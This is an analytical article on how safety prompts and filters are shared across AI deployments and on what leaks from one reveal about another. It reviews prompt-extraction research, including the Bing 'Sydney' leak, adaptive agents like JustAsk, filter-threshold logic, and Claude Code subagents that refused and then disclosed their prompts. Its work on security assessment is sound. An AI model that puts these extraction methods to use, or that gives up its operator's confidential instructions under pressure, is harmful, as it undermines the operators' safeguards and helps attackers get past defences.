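# What one AI deployment's leaked safety prompts and guardrails reveal about others that share them

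## Where an AI product keeps its safety rules, and why a leak might spread

A large language model is a program that writes text, and increasingly operates other software, by repeatedly predicting what should come next. The companies that sell access to these models put safety rules around them. Some rules are written instructions to the model, and others are separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs. Companies hide many of these rules from users. They may also reuse rules across products, since writing and testing them takes work. This reuse is a security concern because someone who extracts the rules from one product may learn something about another product whose rules are better protected.

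### One model, several deployments

The worry concerns deployments more than models. A model is a trained set of numerical weights. A deployment is that model as a company offers it in a particular product or interface, with its own instructions, filters and tools. For example, the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, according to its *Release notes*. People can use the model in the Claude chat app or in Claude Code, an agent that reads, edits and runs code. Other companies can build on it through an API, a programming interface that lets their software send requests to the model. These deployments all use the same model with different instructions, filters and tools.

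Every conversation in Anthropic's chat apps begins with a block of instructions called the system prompt. The company's documentation page *System prompts* explains that these instructions supply current information and encourage certain behaviours, and that updates to them do not apply to the API. The apps themselves use more than one version of the prompt, and for each current model Anthropic publishes only the one it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

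Claude Code has a different prompt, mostly about coding, which also contains security and safety instructions. Developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's toolkit may not use that prompt. If they set no prompt, the toolkit supplies a minimal one that, as Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts* warns, leaves out the security and safety instructions. If they write their own, the toolkit sends only what they wrote. Two agents running on the same model can therefore differ in whether their prompts include any of Anthropic's safety instructions.

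The filters vary less in this example. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to a Fable model, but what happens after a block depends on the product. The chat apps and Claude Code by default pass many blocked requests to a less capable model, while API customers have to set this up themselves, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. OpenAI's products differ in a similar way. If OpenAI's monitor pauses a task being run by its GPT-6 Astra model, users of ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but on the API the task stops, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

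Two deployments of the same model can have very different defences. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released in June 2026, have the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that Mythos 5, which is in limited release to selected organisations, has the same capabilities as Fable 5 but lacks its safety filters. So it makes little sense to call a model well or badly defended without naming the deployment. In what follows, "weakest deployment" means the one that reveals its safety rules most easily among deployments that share them. It may well run the most capable model of the group.

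### Five places for a safety rule

A guardrail is any mechanism meant to stop unwanted requests or outputs. A deployment's defence configuration is its full set of safety instructions, filters, thresholds and routing rules. The simplest way for a configuration to leak is for the model to repeat it, but the model can repeat a rule only if the rule is in the text it receives. Common kinds of guardrail differ in whether their rules appear in that text.

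**Training.** Developers train models to decline certain requests, and the learned behaviour is stored in the model's weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures this layer by itself. Without OpenAI's production filters, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts. The text of a trained rule isn't in the model's context, so the model can't copy it from there. The model can still describe the rule if a user asks, but it may be guessing or repeating fragments of policy documents memorised during training. An outsider learns more by observing which requests the model declines.

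**The system prompt.** This is text that the operator places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, write the arrangement as

$$r \leftarrow \mathrm{LM}(p, q),$$

where the language model LM produces a reply *r* from the hidden prompt *p* and the user's query *q*. They note that *p* may contain business information and compliance instructions as well as safety mechanisms. The model reads all of it and could repeat all of it, and researchers have indeed got models to do so. (Recovering a hidden prompt by interacting with a deployment, word for word or in substance, is called extraction.) Jiang and colleagues point out that the only way to make *p* perfectly private is to withhold it from the model, which would also make it useless.

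Much the same is true of text that an application adds later. Anthropic explains that Claude Code adds a project's standing instructions and reminders from its own software to the conversation, without changing the system prompt. The model reads this text too, so a rule placed there is no more secret than one in the system prompt.

**Input and output filters**, or classifiers, are separate components that score text for harm, and are often language models themselves. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built a pair of them. The team wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A model then generated examples of each kind, and the team trained the filters on those examples, which put the rules into the filters' weights.

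Other filters read a written policy each time they run. UC San Diego's *Safety and security* guide shows developers how to supply a policy to gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI filter model, which then applies it to requests. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses long policies, including one on harassment of more than 300 lines, and the classifying model reads the full document for every conversation.

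Neither design requires the guarded model to receive the rule, and a model cannot repeat what it never received. The filter model could perhaps repeat a policy it reads, but users do not normally converse with it. They see its decisions, sometimes with a label. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company's API labels a blocked request with the policy area that triggered the filter, such as "cyber" or "bio". OpenAI also uses filters that look for patterns in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing a reply) instead of reading text. OpenAI trains and tunes these filters separately for each model.

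Instead of refusing a flagged request, a deployment can route it to another model. For the Fable models, Anthropic currently sends biology, chemistry and life-science requests to Claude Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. It simply blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning. On the API, the routing table is on Anthropic's servers and not in the text the model receives, so the model can't reveal it unless someone also writes it into a prompt. The switch is still easy to see, because the response names the model that answered and the chat apps notify the user.

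**Account-level checks** follow a customer across many requests. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, written for developers who use GPT-5 and later models, describes what happens when an organisation repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds. The organisation first gets errors and a warning email, then loses access if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. For suspicious cybersecurity traffic, OpenAI may revoke access for a single end user if the developer has given each user an identifier. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access. Verification is also an account-level check. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, only to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes.

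The model need not see any of these records or thresholds. For accounts it assesses as higher risk, OpenAI applies a stricter boundary on what the model will help with. If an operator switched on such a boundary with a line of text, the model could repeat that line, but not the thresholds that put the account in the stricter group.

Operators stack these layers because each one sometimes fails. ARI's policy paper *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* gives an example in which five layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, so only 0.001% of attacks get past all five. That share would be much higher if the layers tended to fail on the same attacks, and a disguise that fools one language model may fool another with similar training. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from the filters to make their failures less correlated.

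### The filter pipeline

The pair of filters that Sharma and colleagues built can serve as the basic pattern. Let *x* be the request and *y* the model's reply. The input filter gives the request a score *s*<sub>in</sub>(*x*), the output filter gives the reply a score *s*<sub>out</sub>(*y*), and a higher score means that harm is more likely. The operator chooses a threshold τ for each. Then

$$\text{release } y \iff s_{\text{in}}(x) < \tau_{\text{in}} \ \text{ and } \ s_{\text{out}}(y) < \tau_{\text{out}}.$$

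Chat products show a reply while the model is still writing it, so the output filter produces a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word). The deployment stops the reply as soon as one score crosses the threshold. In the formula, *s*<sub>out</sub>(*y*) is the highest score the reply reaches.

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners should never be stored together. The question is harmless, and the example constitution in Sharma and colleagues expressly permits explaining the properties of household chemicals. Suppose also that both filters have a threshold of 0.50 (all numbers here are invented). The input filter scores the question 0.08, so the model receives it, preceded by the system prompt. The model's training could still lead it to decline, and the output filter would presumably let the refusal through, since a refusal is harmless text. Here, the model answers. The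 output score stays near 0.03 for the opening sentences, rises to 0.34 where the reply warns of a toxic gas, and then drops again. Because the peak is below 0.50, the user gets the whole answer.

An output threshold of 0.30 would have cut off the same reply in the middle of the warning. Lower thresholds catch more harmful replies but also cut off more harmless ones, so operators have to choose a balance. For one comparison in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds so that the filters refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The thresholds and the filters are both part of the defence configuration, and the model has access to neither.

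If the input filter had scored the question 0.60, a chat app with routing might have passed the question to another model, while an API without routing would have returned a refusal. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* notes that developers can see the same label, "refusal", whether a filter blocks the question or the model itself declines to answer.

Real systems are more complicated than the formula. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack its first filters in a bug-bounty programme, which paid for successful breaks. One report looked like a complete break until Sharma and colleagues traced it to an implementation error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged the reply. Cunningham and colleagues later replaced the separate filters with one that scores the reply together with the request, changing *s*<sub>out</sub>(*y*) to *s*(*x*, *y*), because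 a reply can look harmless until one knows the question. They then split the work into two stages. The first filter uses little compute and screens everything, escalating what looks suspicious to a second, which uses more compute and decides whether to block. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the earlier filters. The formula's logic still holds, since a reply reaches the user only if every score that can block it is on the allowed side of its threshold.

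### The argument in four premises

Take two deployments, A and B, where B is the better defended. The claim is that a leak from A weakens B. Spelled out, it rests on four premises:

1. **Disclosure.** A reveals its defence configuration, or some part of it.
2. **Sharing.** B uses the same part.
3. **Usefulness.** Knowing that part helps an attacker against B, for instance by raising the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the defence.
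4. **Reliance.** B's protection depended on that part being unknown.

The conclusion needs all four premises. Without disclosure, the attacker has nothing from A to use against B. Without sharing, the attacker has learned only about A. If the knowledge is no use, B is as hard to attack as before. The fourth premise is easy to confuse with the third, but the third can be true when the fourth is false. An attacker who knows B's rules may waste fewer attempts and still never get through, because B is strong enough to hold against someone who knows them. Security engineers call reliance on a secret design "security by obscurity" and warn against it with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

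The four premises must also be about the same part of the configuration. For example, A's system prompt may have leaked, while A and B share a filter and B depends on the filter's thresholds staying secret. This doesn't show that B is in danger, because the leak did not expose the thresholds. The conclusion would follow if the leaked prompt disclosed the thresholds, or if B relied on the wording of that same prompt.

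## Recovering hidden instructions, and why some deployments reveal more than others

The first of the four premises is that deployment A disclosed its rules. Rules in the system prompt are usually extracted through the model's output. The extracted text may copy the hidden prompt *p* word for word, or it may give the right rules in different words. The model may also have made the text up, since a language model can write a plausible system prompt for almost any assistant, including one that has no prompt.

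These outcomes are hard to tell apart without the original prompt. Suppose A's prompt contains the invented rule "Do not recommend doses; refer the user to a pharmacist". A reply that repeats the sentence recovers it verbatim, and one that says the assistant leaves doses to pharmacists recovers its substance. If the assistant instead replies that it never discusses medicine, it has either paraphrased badly or made up a rule, and an attacker who relies on that answer may test B for a ban that neither product has. A claim of extraction therefore needs to be checked against something other than the model's output. The studies below differ a good deal in how strong that check is.

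### Early leaks and the first measurements

Software developer Simon Willison's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) recorded some of the first public examples of a user's text overriding a developer's instructions. Riley Goodside had shown that user text could make GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, abandon the translation task a developer had given it. Five months later, in February, Willison (2023) quoted rules from a hidden prompt that Kevin Liu had obtained from Microsoft's Bing Chat. The rules gave the assistant the internal alias "Sydney", which it was not to disclose, and barred it from writing jokes or stories for influential politicians. They also required it to decline requests for the rules because they were "confidential and permanent".

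At first, readers could not tell whether the text was real. A Microsoft spokesperson later confirmed that Liu's prompt was genuine, according to a February 14 update to Ars Technica's report *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023).

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, did not need a company's confirmation, because they supplied the prompts themselves. They put known prompts from three collections into 11 models, including GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, and tried to recover them with a fixed set of queries. Recovering one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar. They scored each guess *g* against the true prompt *p* in two ways:

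$$\text{exact match} \iff \text{every sentence of } p \text{ appears in } g,$$

$$\text{approximate match} \iff \frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(p,g)|}{|p|} \ge 0.9.$$

LCS is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. So an approximate match means at least 90% of the prompt's tokens appear in the guess in the same order.

Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the prompts from every model by the approximate measure. The averages ranged from 67.9% for Alpaca-7B, a small research model, to 95.2% for the largest Llama 2 model. By the exact measure, they ranged from 42.5% to 74.1%. For Vicuna 1.5-13B, another research model, the team recovered 94.2% of prompts approximately but 42.5% exactly. Some of that gap is trivial, because one changed capital letter prevents an exact match.

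The prompts in this experiment were mostly short, and the models had no instruction to keep them private, so the results show that models will readily repeat their instructions when nobody has told them not to. Zhang and colleagues also extracted consistent prompts from four commercial products, including Bing Chat, whose prompt did include an instruction to keep it secret. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini cite a larger 2025 survey of real products, in which Ogundoyin and colleagues judged 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions) to be vulnerable to extraction.

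An attacker cannot compare a guess with *p*, so Zhang and colleagues also asked whether one could recognise a correct guess without it. They trained a separate model on 16,000 extraction attempts with known answers to estimate how much of a guess was correct from the agreement between attempts. When the estimate was above 90%, the guess was right more than 90% of the time for most models, and about 80% of the time for Alpaca-7B. Agreement between attempts is therefore evidence of a recovery, although every case tested had a prompt to recover.

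Zhang and colleagues also used a good guess at a service's prompt to work out which of six models the service was running. They were right for 71.7% of 60 test services. This method might help an attacker looking for related deployments.

### What counts as a match

Companies sometimes publish their prompts, so researchers can check leaks against them. Zhang and colleagues extracted a prompt from Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024 and compared it with a public version dated nine days earlier. The two were close, but the extracted text lacked three sentences and had one extra. Repeated extractions showed the same differences, so these plausibly came from a change to the prompt between the two dates rather than from extraction errors.

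Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, made the same kind of check on a larger scale. They collected 407 leaked, reconstructed or published prompts from 62 vendors. For five Claude models, they could compare a leaked file with Anthropic's published prompt, and they measured the share of the published prompt's five-word sequences that also appeared in the leak. Four leaked files contained between 76% and 94% of these sequences, and the fifth, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, contained 38%.

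That is decent support for the four, but only for part of each file. The leaked prompts averaged 20,215 words and the official ones 3,080. Most of the extra text concerns tools. It may well be genuine, since Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts it uses with web search on, but no official text confirms it. For 341 of the 407 files, Patsakis and colleagues didn't even find a near-identical copy in another collection. The leaked prompts also change much more between releases. The official Claude Sonnet prompts gained or lost about 1,300 words on average, while a series of leaked Claude prompts gained or lost about 15,000. Patsakis and colleagues take this as a sign that the record of leaks is unstable, and warn against treating that record as a history of the product.

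Even when the true prompt is known, a similarity score can mislead. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) score two supposed recoveries of a prompt that tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. One reverses the meaning and tells the agent to refuse both tasks, yet it scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a standard measure of shared word order, and 97 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the texts. The other keeps the meaning in a terse, structured form but scores only 27 on ROUGE-L and 87 on BERTScore.

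The reversed text would pass as an approximate match under the formula above, since it contains all but one of the original's words in order, or about 95%. This matters more in a safety rule than in most text, because changing "should" to "must refuse to" reverses the instruction. Li and colleagues prefer scores that compare whole sentences and look for the prompt's key terms. They also give the recovered prompt to a system and check whether the system behaves like the original.

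### The claim that all 41 models leaked

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the broadest result so far. Their automated agent, JustAsk, extracted system prompts from all 41 models in their main test. They class 12 as closed models (available only through a company's interface), 23 as open-weight models (anyone can download the weights) and 6 as community fine-tunes (versions that other developers have trained further). The agent had up to 20 attempts per model and adapted its approach to each one. The tests date from January 2026.

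For nearly all of these models, Zheng and colleagues had no true prompt to compare with, so they relied on agreement. They turned each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared answers *A* and *B* by cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B) = \frac{e_A \cdot e_B}{\lVert e_A\rVert\,\lVert e_B\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. They measured how similar the answers were when the agent repeated one approach, and how similar they were across different approaches. The average of the two is the consistency score:

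$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(C_{\text{self}} + C_{\text{cross}}).$$

A model counted as extracted if *C* was at least 0.7.

The 100% figure depends heavily on the threshold of 0.7, which Zheng and colleagues chose after looking at how scores were distributed across successful and failed attempts. The lowest-scoring model only just cleared it, with 0.715. The success rate falls to 90.2% at a threshold of 0.75, 73.2% at 0.80, and 46.3%, or 19 models, at 0.85. According to a caption to the full results, two models have a recorded self-consistency score, but the table lists one for all 41. This discrepancy is unexplained, though the caption may be out of date.

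The quality ratings are more modest than the success rate. Zheng and colleagues rated 2% of the recoveries as verbatim, 29% as strong in substance and 68% as weak, which works out at one, 12 and 28 of the 41 models. A strong recovery contained specific rules and an order of priority among them, while a weak one contained a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless. The abstract's phrase "full or near-complete system prompt recovery" fits only the verbatim case and perhaps the 12 strong ones.

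A worked example in the paper shows how a weak recovery can count as a success. Two approaches get a model to reply that it is an assistant made by a certain company, that it tries to be helpful, safe and honest, and that it declines harmful requests. The example is counted as a success because the similarity between the two replies is 0.891, but almost any commercial chatbot could give that description from its training alone.

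xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was the only verbatim case, and it is the best check on the method because xAI had published its system prompt. The extracted text had a similarity of 0.89 to the published prompt. JustAsk recovered the markup around the policy section, the instruction to be as truthful as possible, and details about subscriptions, which a generic self-description would be unlikely to include. However, Zheng and colleagues call Grok the most transparent model they tested, so the check confirms the method only where extraction was easiest.

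Zheng and colleagues have other checks, of varying strength. For one component of Claude Code, the extracted text had a similarity of 0.94 to a prompt recovered from the installed software. The scores were 0.872 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.671 for OpenAI's Codex CLI, both of which have public source code. They also point out that the extracted prompts follow the structure researchers expect of system prompts, but this proves little, because a model inventing a prompt would probably follow it too.

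Zheng and colleagues' most general defence of the consistency score is that it had a correlation of 0.94 with similarity to the true prompt in conversations where they knew that prompt. This is strong evidence that the score tracks accuracy when there is a prompt to recover, but it doesn't cover a model that has no prompt and describes itself the same way every time. They accept part of this in their limitations, writing that the score measures agreement rather than accuracy for models without a public prompt.

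Some of the answers were wrong. Of the 41 models, 11 named a developer other than their own, and six of those never named the right one in repeated attempts. Five named OpenAI at least once. Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, named three developers depending on the approach, and still passed with a score of 0.770. StepFun is unlikely to have written a system prompt that credits DeepSeek. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these errors come from training on other companies' outputs, which is plausible. But if the developer's name came from training, the rest of the "prompt" may have too.

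JustAsk may also have tried to extract system prompts that did not exist. Zheng and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a programming interface to models from many companies, where the customer normally writes the system prompt. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) used the same service for *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, and their software had to send a system prompt with every conversation. A provider can add its own hidden text, as the Grok result suggests xAI did, but an outsider can't assume that every provider does.

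According to the notes on JustAsk's first attempt with Claude Opus 4.5, the model shared its principles but "denied verbatim document". If this means that the model denied having such a document, the denial may have been accurate, since Anthropic's chat-app prompts do not apply to its API. Later attempts produced consistent descriptions of the model's behaviour, and JustAsk counted it as a success.

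This doesn't cast doubt on extraction in general, since people have extracted real prompts from Bing Chat, Grok and Claude Code. But the study supports a narrower claim than its headline. Its agent got a stable self-description from all 41 models and detailed rules from about a third of them.

### The same prompt in different models

Zheng and colleagues also found that extraction took an average of 4.8 conversational turns for closed models, 2.4 for open-weight models and 1.3 for fine-tunes. They attribute the difference to commercial investment in safety, which may be part of the explanation. But the models did not share a prompt, and some may have had none, so the number of turns could mostly reflect how readily each model describes itself.

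A fairer comparison puts known prompts into several models. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, did this with five models, three collections of prompts and three kinds of query. They counted an extraction as successful when the reply's cosine similarity to the true prompt was at least 0.9. On a collection of short role descriptions, GPT-4 revealed 97% to 99% of prompts, depending on the query, and the newer GPT-4.1 revealed 29% to 41%. On a collection of longer prompts, however, GPT-4.1 leaked more often than GPT-4 for two of the three kinds of query.

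Which models leak most can also depend on the extraction method. Zheng and colleagues gave four models the same 1,168-token prompt and tried to recover it with JustAsk and three earlier methods. GPT-4o leaked least under all four methods. DeepSeek V3 leaked most under two of the earlier methods, Claude Sonnet 4 under the third, and Gemini Flash under JustAsk. An operator who wants to find the weakest deployment in a group can't rely on one test with one prompt.

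The most recent models in Zheng and colleagues' controlled tests were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each received a known prompt under three conditions: no instruction about secrecy, one sentence asking it not to share the configuration, and a long "attack-aware" instruction that listed known extraction techniques. The figures measure how similar the extracted text was to the true prompt, so a lower figure means better protection.

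| Model | No instruction | "Do not reveal" | Attack-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple request cut average similarity by 6.0%, and the attack-aware instruction cut it by 18.4%. The differences between models were at least as large as the effect of the instructions. By this measure, Grok with the attack-aware instruction still revealed more than Claude with no instruction.

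These scores are hard to interpret because Zheng and colleagues filled in a shared template for each of the four prompts with the identity and guidelines that the same model had given in the earlier extraction test. A model that ignored its prompt and described itself as usual would therefore produce something similar to the "true" prompt. The paper doesn't report scores for the same models with no prompt, so we can't tell how much of a score of 0.6 comes from the prompt. The same problem affects the conclusion that no instruction gave complete protection because all scores stayed above 0.5. Small gaps between scores also mean little. Repeated runs on the same model in another of their tests had standard deviations of up to 0.15, so the difference between GPT-5.2 and Grok in the first column could easily be noise.

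To rule out invented answers, Serpa and colleagues gave 363 models on OpenRouter the same prompt, which contained a random code of 16 letters and digits and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, then tried to extract the code, and only an exact copy counted. There are about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> possible codes, so a model can't produce the right one by making something up.

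The campaign recovered the code from 296 models, or 82%. Another 50 withheld it, and 17 could not take part, for example because they produced only audio. The 50 withheld it despite repeated attempts, with roughly 2,700 further conversations in the later part of the campaign yielding only one more disclosure. The newest models tended to withhold the code, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 disclosed it.

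But newer models were not always safer. GPT-5 withheld the code, while its successors GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 disclosed it. Hermes 3 405B, an old open-weight model, also withheld it, but the later Hermes 4 of the same size did not. Xiaomi's MiMo 2.6 Pro leaked only part of the code, which did not count as a disclosure, while a listing called MiMo 2.6 Pro Ultraspeed disclosed all of it. If Ultraspeed is the same model on faster hardware, as the name suggests, the way a company serves a model may also affect whether it discloses the code.

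According to Serpa and colleagues, a disclosure shows only that the model put a user's request above its instructions at least once. It doesn't show that the model would reveal a password or a safety policy, because a model may treat meaningful secrets differently from a random string. A refusal also doesn't prove that the model is secure. The researchers tested one secret, did not repeat attempts systematically, and make no claim about other models from the same company.

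General capability is also a weak predictor of leakage. Across the 11 models in the 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between a model's score on a standard knowledge test and the share of prompts it leaked. With so few models, that could be chance. There is still reason to expect some link, because a more capable model can be better at doing what an attacker asks. When the researchers added a filter that blocked copies of the prompt and adapted their queries to it, they recovered almost nothing from the small Alpaca-7B but 68% to 80% of prompts from the largest Llama 2 model, which followed their instructions better.

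How much a deployment reveals also depends on the product around the model. Li and colleagues built or collected 150 prompts, from simple personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000, and tried a standard extraction method on them. The method worked less well as the prompts grew longer and more structured, and worse still when the service returned only the final answer, without the intermediate reasoning and tool calls. So an agent that shows users only its finished work may reveal less than a chat window with the same model and prompt. Li and colleagues later built a stronger method for such settings, so this protection may not last.

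### Weak or talkative

A deployment may reveal its prompt despite instructions or training to protect it, or because it was given no reason to keep the prompt private. Bing Chat revealed its prompt even though its rules called for secrecy. The models in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment may simply have had no reason to withhold theirs. Transcripts of the two kinds of leak can look the same.

Telling a model to keep its prompt secret can show whether it had revealed the prompt only because it lacked that instruction, or whether it fails to protect the prompt even when told to. Das and colleagues tried this in a second round of tests. GPT-4, which had revealed as many as 99% of its prompts, revealed none once it had an instruction to protect them. Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, still revealed 65% to 75% with the same kind of instruction.

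Test results depend on how hard the attacker tries. Das and colleagues used fixed queries, and GPT-4 resisted all of them. Serpa and colleagues used an adaptive attacker, who adjusts after each response, and GPT-4 disclosed the code despite an explicit order to protect it. A deployment that seems merely verbose in a quick test may prove weak in a longer one. This may also help explain why a simple instruction worked so well for Das and colleagues but cut similarity by only 6.0% for Zheng and colleagues, whose agent was also adaptive. These two teams also measured different things. A drop in similarity from 0.91 to 0.89 would turn a successful attack into a failed one in Das and colleagues' study but barely change the result in Zheng and colleagues' study.

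Grok is a hard case because it is a capable model whose openness Zheng and colleagues describe as a deliberate choice rather than a vulnerability. xAI publishes its prompt. In their controlled test, the one-sentence request for secrecy lowered Grok's similarity by 13.7%, more than for any other model, and had no effect on Claude Opus 4.5. Some of Grok's openness was evidently a default that an operator could change. Grok does not always keep secrets when asked, though. In Serpa and colleagues' test, Grok 4.3 and 4.5 revealed the code, while Grok 4.6 and 4.7 did not.

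Claude Code has a main agent that hands work to subagents, each with its own system prompt, and the agents differed in how readily they disclosed those prompts. When Zheng and colleagues asked the main agent for its prompt, it disclosed it immediately. The subagents refused at first, but disclosed theirs after the main agent tried another approach. The five prompts totaled 6,973 tokens and contained safety rules: a ban on file changes by the subagent that explores code, limits on destructive commands, and a policy on which security work to assist with.

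The main agent seems to disclose its instructions readily. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a lack of explicit confidentiality, and anyone could already recover the prompts from the software on their own computer. The subagents seem weaker because they refused and then gave in, though it is unclear whether the refusal came from an instruction or from training. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the same model that resisted JustAsk's early attempts on the API. Testing only the API or only Claude Code would therefore have led to opposite conclusions about how guarded the model was.

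An attacker who wants B's rules can get the same text from A whether A reveals its prompt freely or tries to protect it and fails, but the remedies differ. If A reveals the prompt freely, its operator can instruct it to keep the prompt secret, which may stop casual requests, or accept that the text is public. If A can't protect the prompt, that instruction won't be enough, and an attacker may still learn any of B's rules that also appear in A's prompt.

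## What different deployments share

Even an accurate copy of A's rules matters to B only if B uses them too. A shared configuration is a safety instruction, filter or rule that protects more than one deployment. Two deployments can share in at least five ways: they can contain identical text, apply the same policy in different words, run the same filter model, buy the same filtering service from a vendor, or offer the same underlying model behind different safeguards. Several of these may apply at once, and what a leak from one deployment reveals about the other depends on which ones apply.

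### Identical text, and one policy in different words

Shared text is easiest to see in Anthropic's published prompts, because anyone can compare them. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page that prints the English prompt, has entries dated July 24, October 30 and November 9. The German page, Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), has one dated September 1. The two models' prompts have the same paragraphs on refusing to write malicious code and on legal and financial advice. They also list the same six reminders that Anthropic may insert into a conversation, for instance when a filter fires. Someone who extracted only the Opus 5 prompt would therefore also have these parts of Fable 5.1's prompt, word for word.

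Both prompts also list child-safety rules, six for Opus 5 and seven for Fable 5.1, and five of the rules are identical. If *R*<sub>A</sub> is the set of rules in a leaked prompt and *R*<sub>B</sub> the set in the other prompt, two fractions describe the overlap:

$$\frac{|R_A \cap R_B|}{|R_A|} = \frac{5}{6} \approx 83\%, \qquad \frac{|R_A \cap R_B|}{|R_B|} = \frac{5}{7} \approx 71\%.$$

The first is the share of the leaked rules that apply to the other product, and the second is the share of the other product's rules that the leak reveals. An outsider with only the Opus 5 list couldn't calculate either one, so they couldn't tell which of the six rules Fable 5.1 lacks. They also wouldn't know that Fable 5.1 has two extra rules. One of those requires the model to explain a refusal by citing the principle behind it, without describing the cues that triggered it.

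Elsewhere the two prompts word the same policy differently. Both bar the model from suggesting coping techniques for self-harm that rely on pain or physical discomfort. Fable 5.1's version also bars techniques that imitate the appearance of self-harm, which Opus 5's does not mention. Someone who saw only one version would therefore learn the main rule in the other product but could be wrong about exactly what it covers. A leak is similarly limited when two products enforce a policy by different means. A written rule against malware in A's prompt is good evidence that B's operator wants to prevent malware too, but it reveals almost nothing about how a filter in front of B recognises it.

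Prompts can even mislead readers about which product is stricter. Fable 5.1 is much stricter about biology than Opus 5, even though its weapons rule names only explosives and Opus 5's names chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Fable's filters redirect a large fraction of dual-use biology requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses), while Opus 5 redirects no biology questions.

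Shared text also diverges as prompts are updated. Opus 5's prompt gained guidance on children's medicine doses in October and on helping people decide how to vote in November. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the published prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The newer prompt had long rules against reproducing lyrics and drawing copyrighted characters, and a rewritten paragraph on illegal drugs, but it had lost some rules meant to discourage users from becoming dependent on the model. An old leak may therefore be wrong about what B uses now, even if it accurately shows what A used at the time.

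### One filter in several products

A leaked system prompt rarely reveals a filter's rules, so outsiders learn about a filter mostly from documentation and from watching what it blocks. If two products use the same filter, what outsiders observe in one product may also be true of the other.

Anthropic's support pages set out which kinds of request trigger a filter on each model in its apps, and where the request goes next:

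| Model | Offensive cybersecurity | Biology | Frontier AI development | Extraction of the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No redirection | No redirection | Blocked |

The identical entries for Fable and Opus 5.5 do not prove that the two use one filter. Anthropic calls Opus 5.5's biology and AI-development filters "similar" to Fable's, and says it builds safeguards to match each model's capabilities. The two might share one filter model with different thresholds, or Anthropic might have trained two filters separately on a common policy. OpenAI trains its activation filters for each model, so those would have to be the second kind.

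Even one filter can make different decisions in two products. Suppose that A and B use the same filter and it gives a request a score of 0.40 in both (the numbers are invented). If A's threshold is 0.50 and B's is 0.30, then

$$s(x) = 0.40 < \tau_A = 0.50 \quad \text{but} \quad s(x) = 0.40 \ge \tau_B = 0.30,$$

so A passes the request to its model and B blocks it. Seeing the request succeed in A shows that the filter's score was below A's threshold. It does not show where B's threshold lies.

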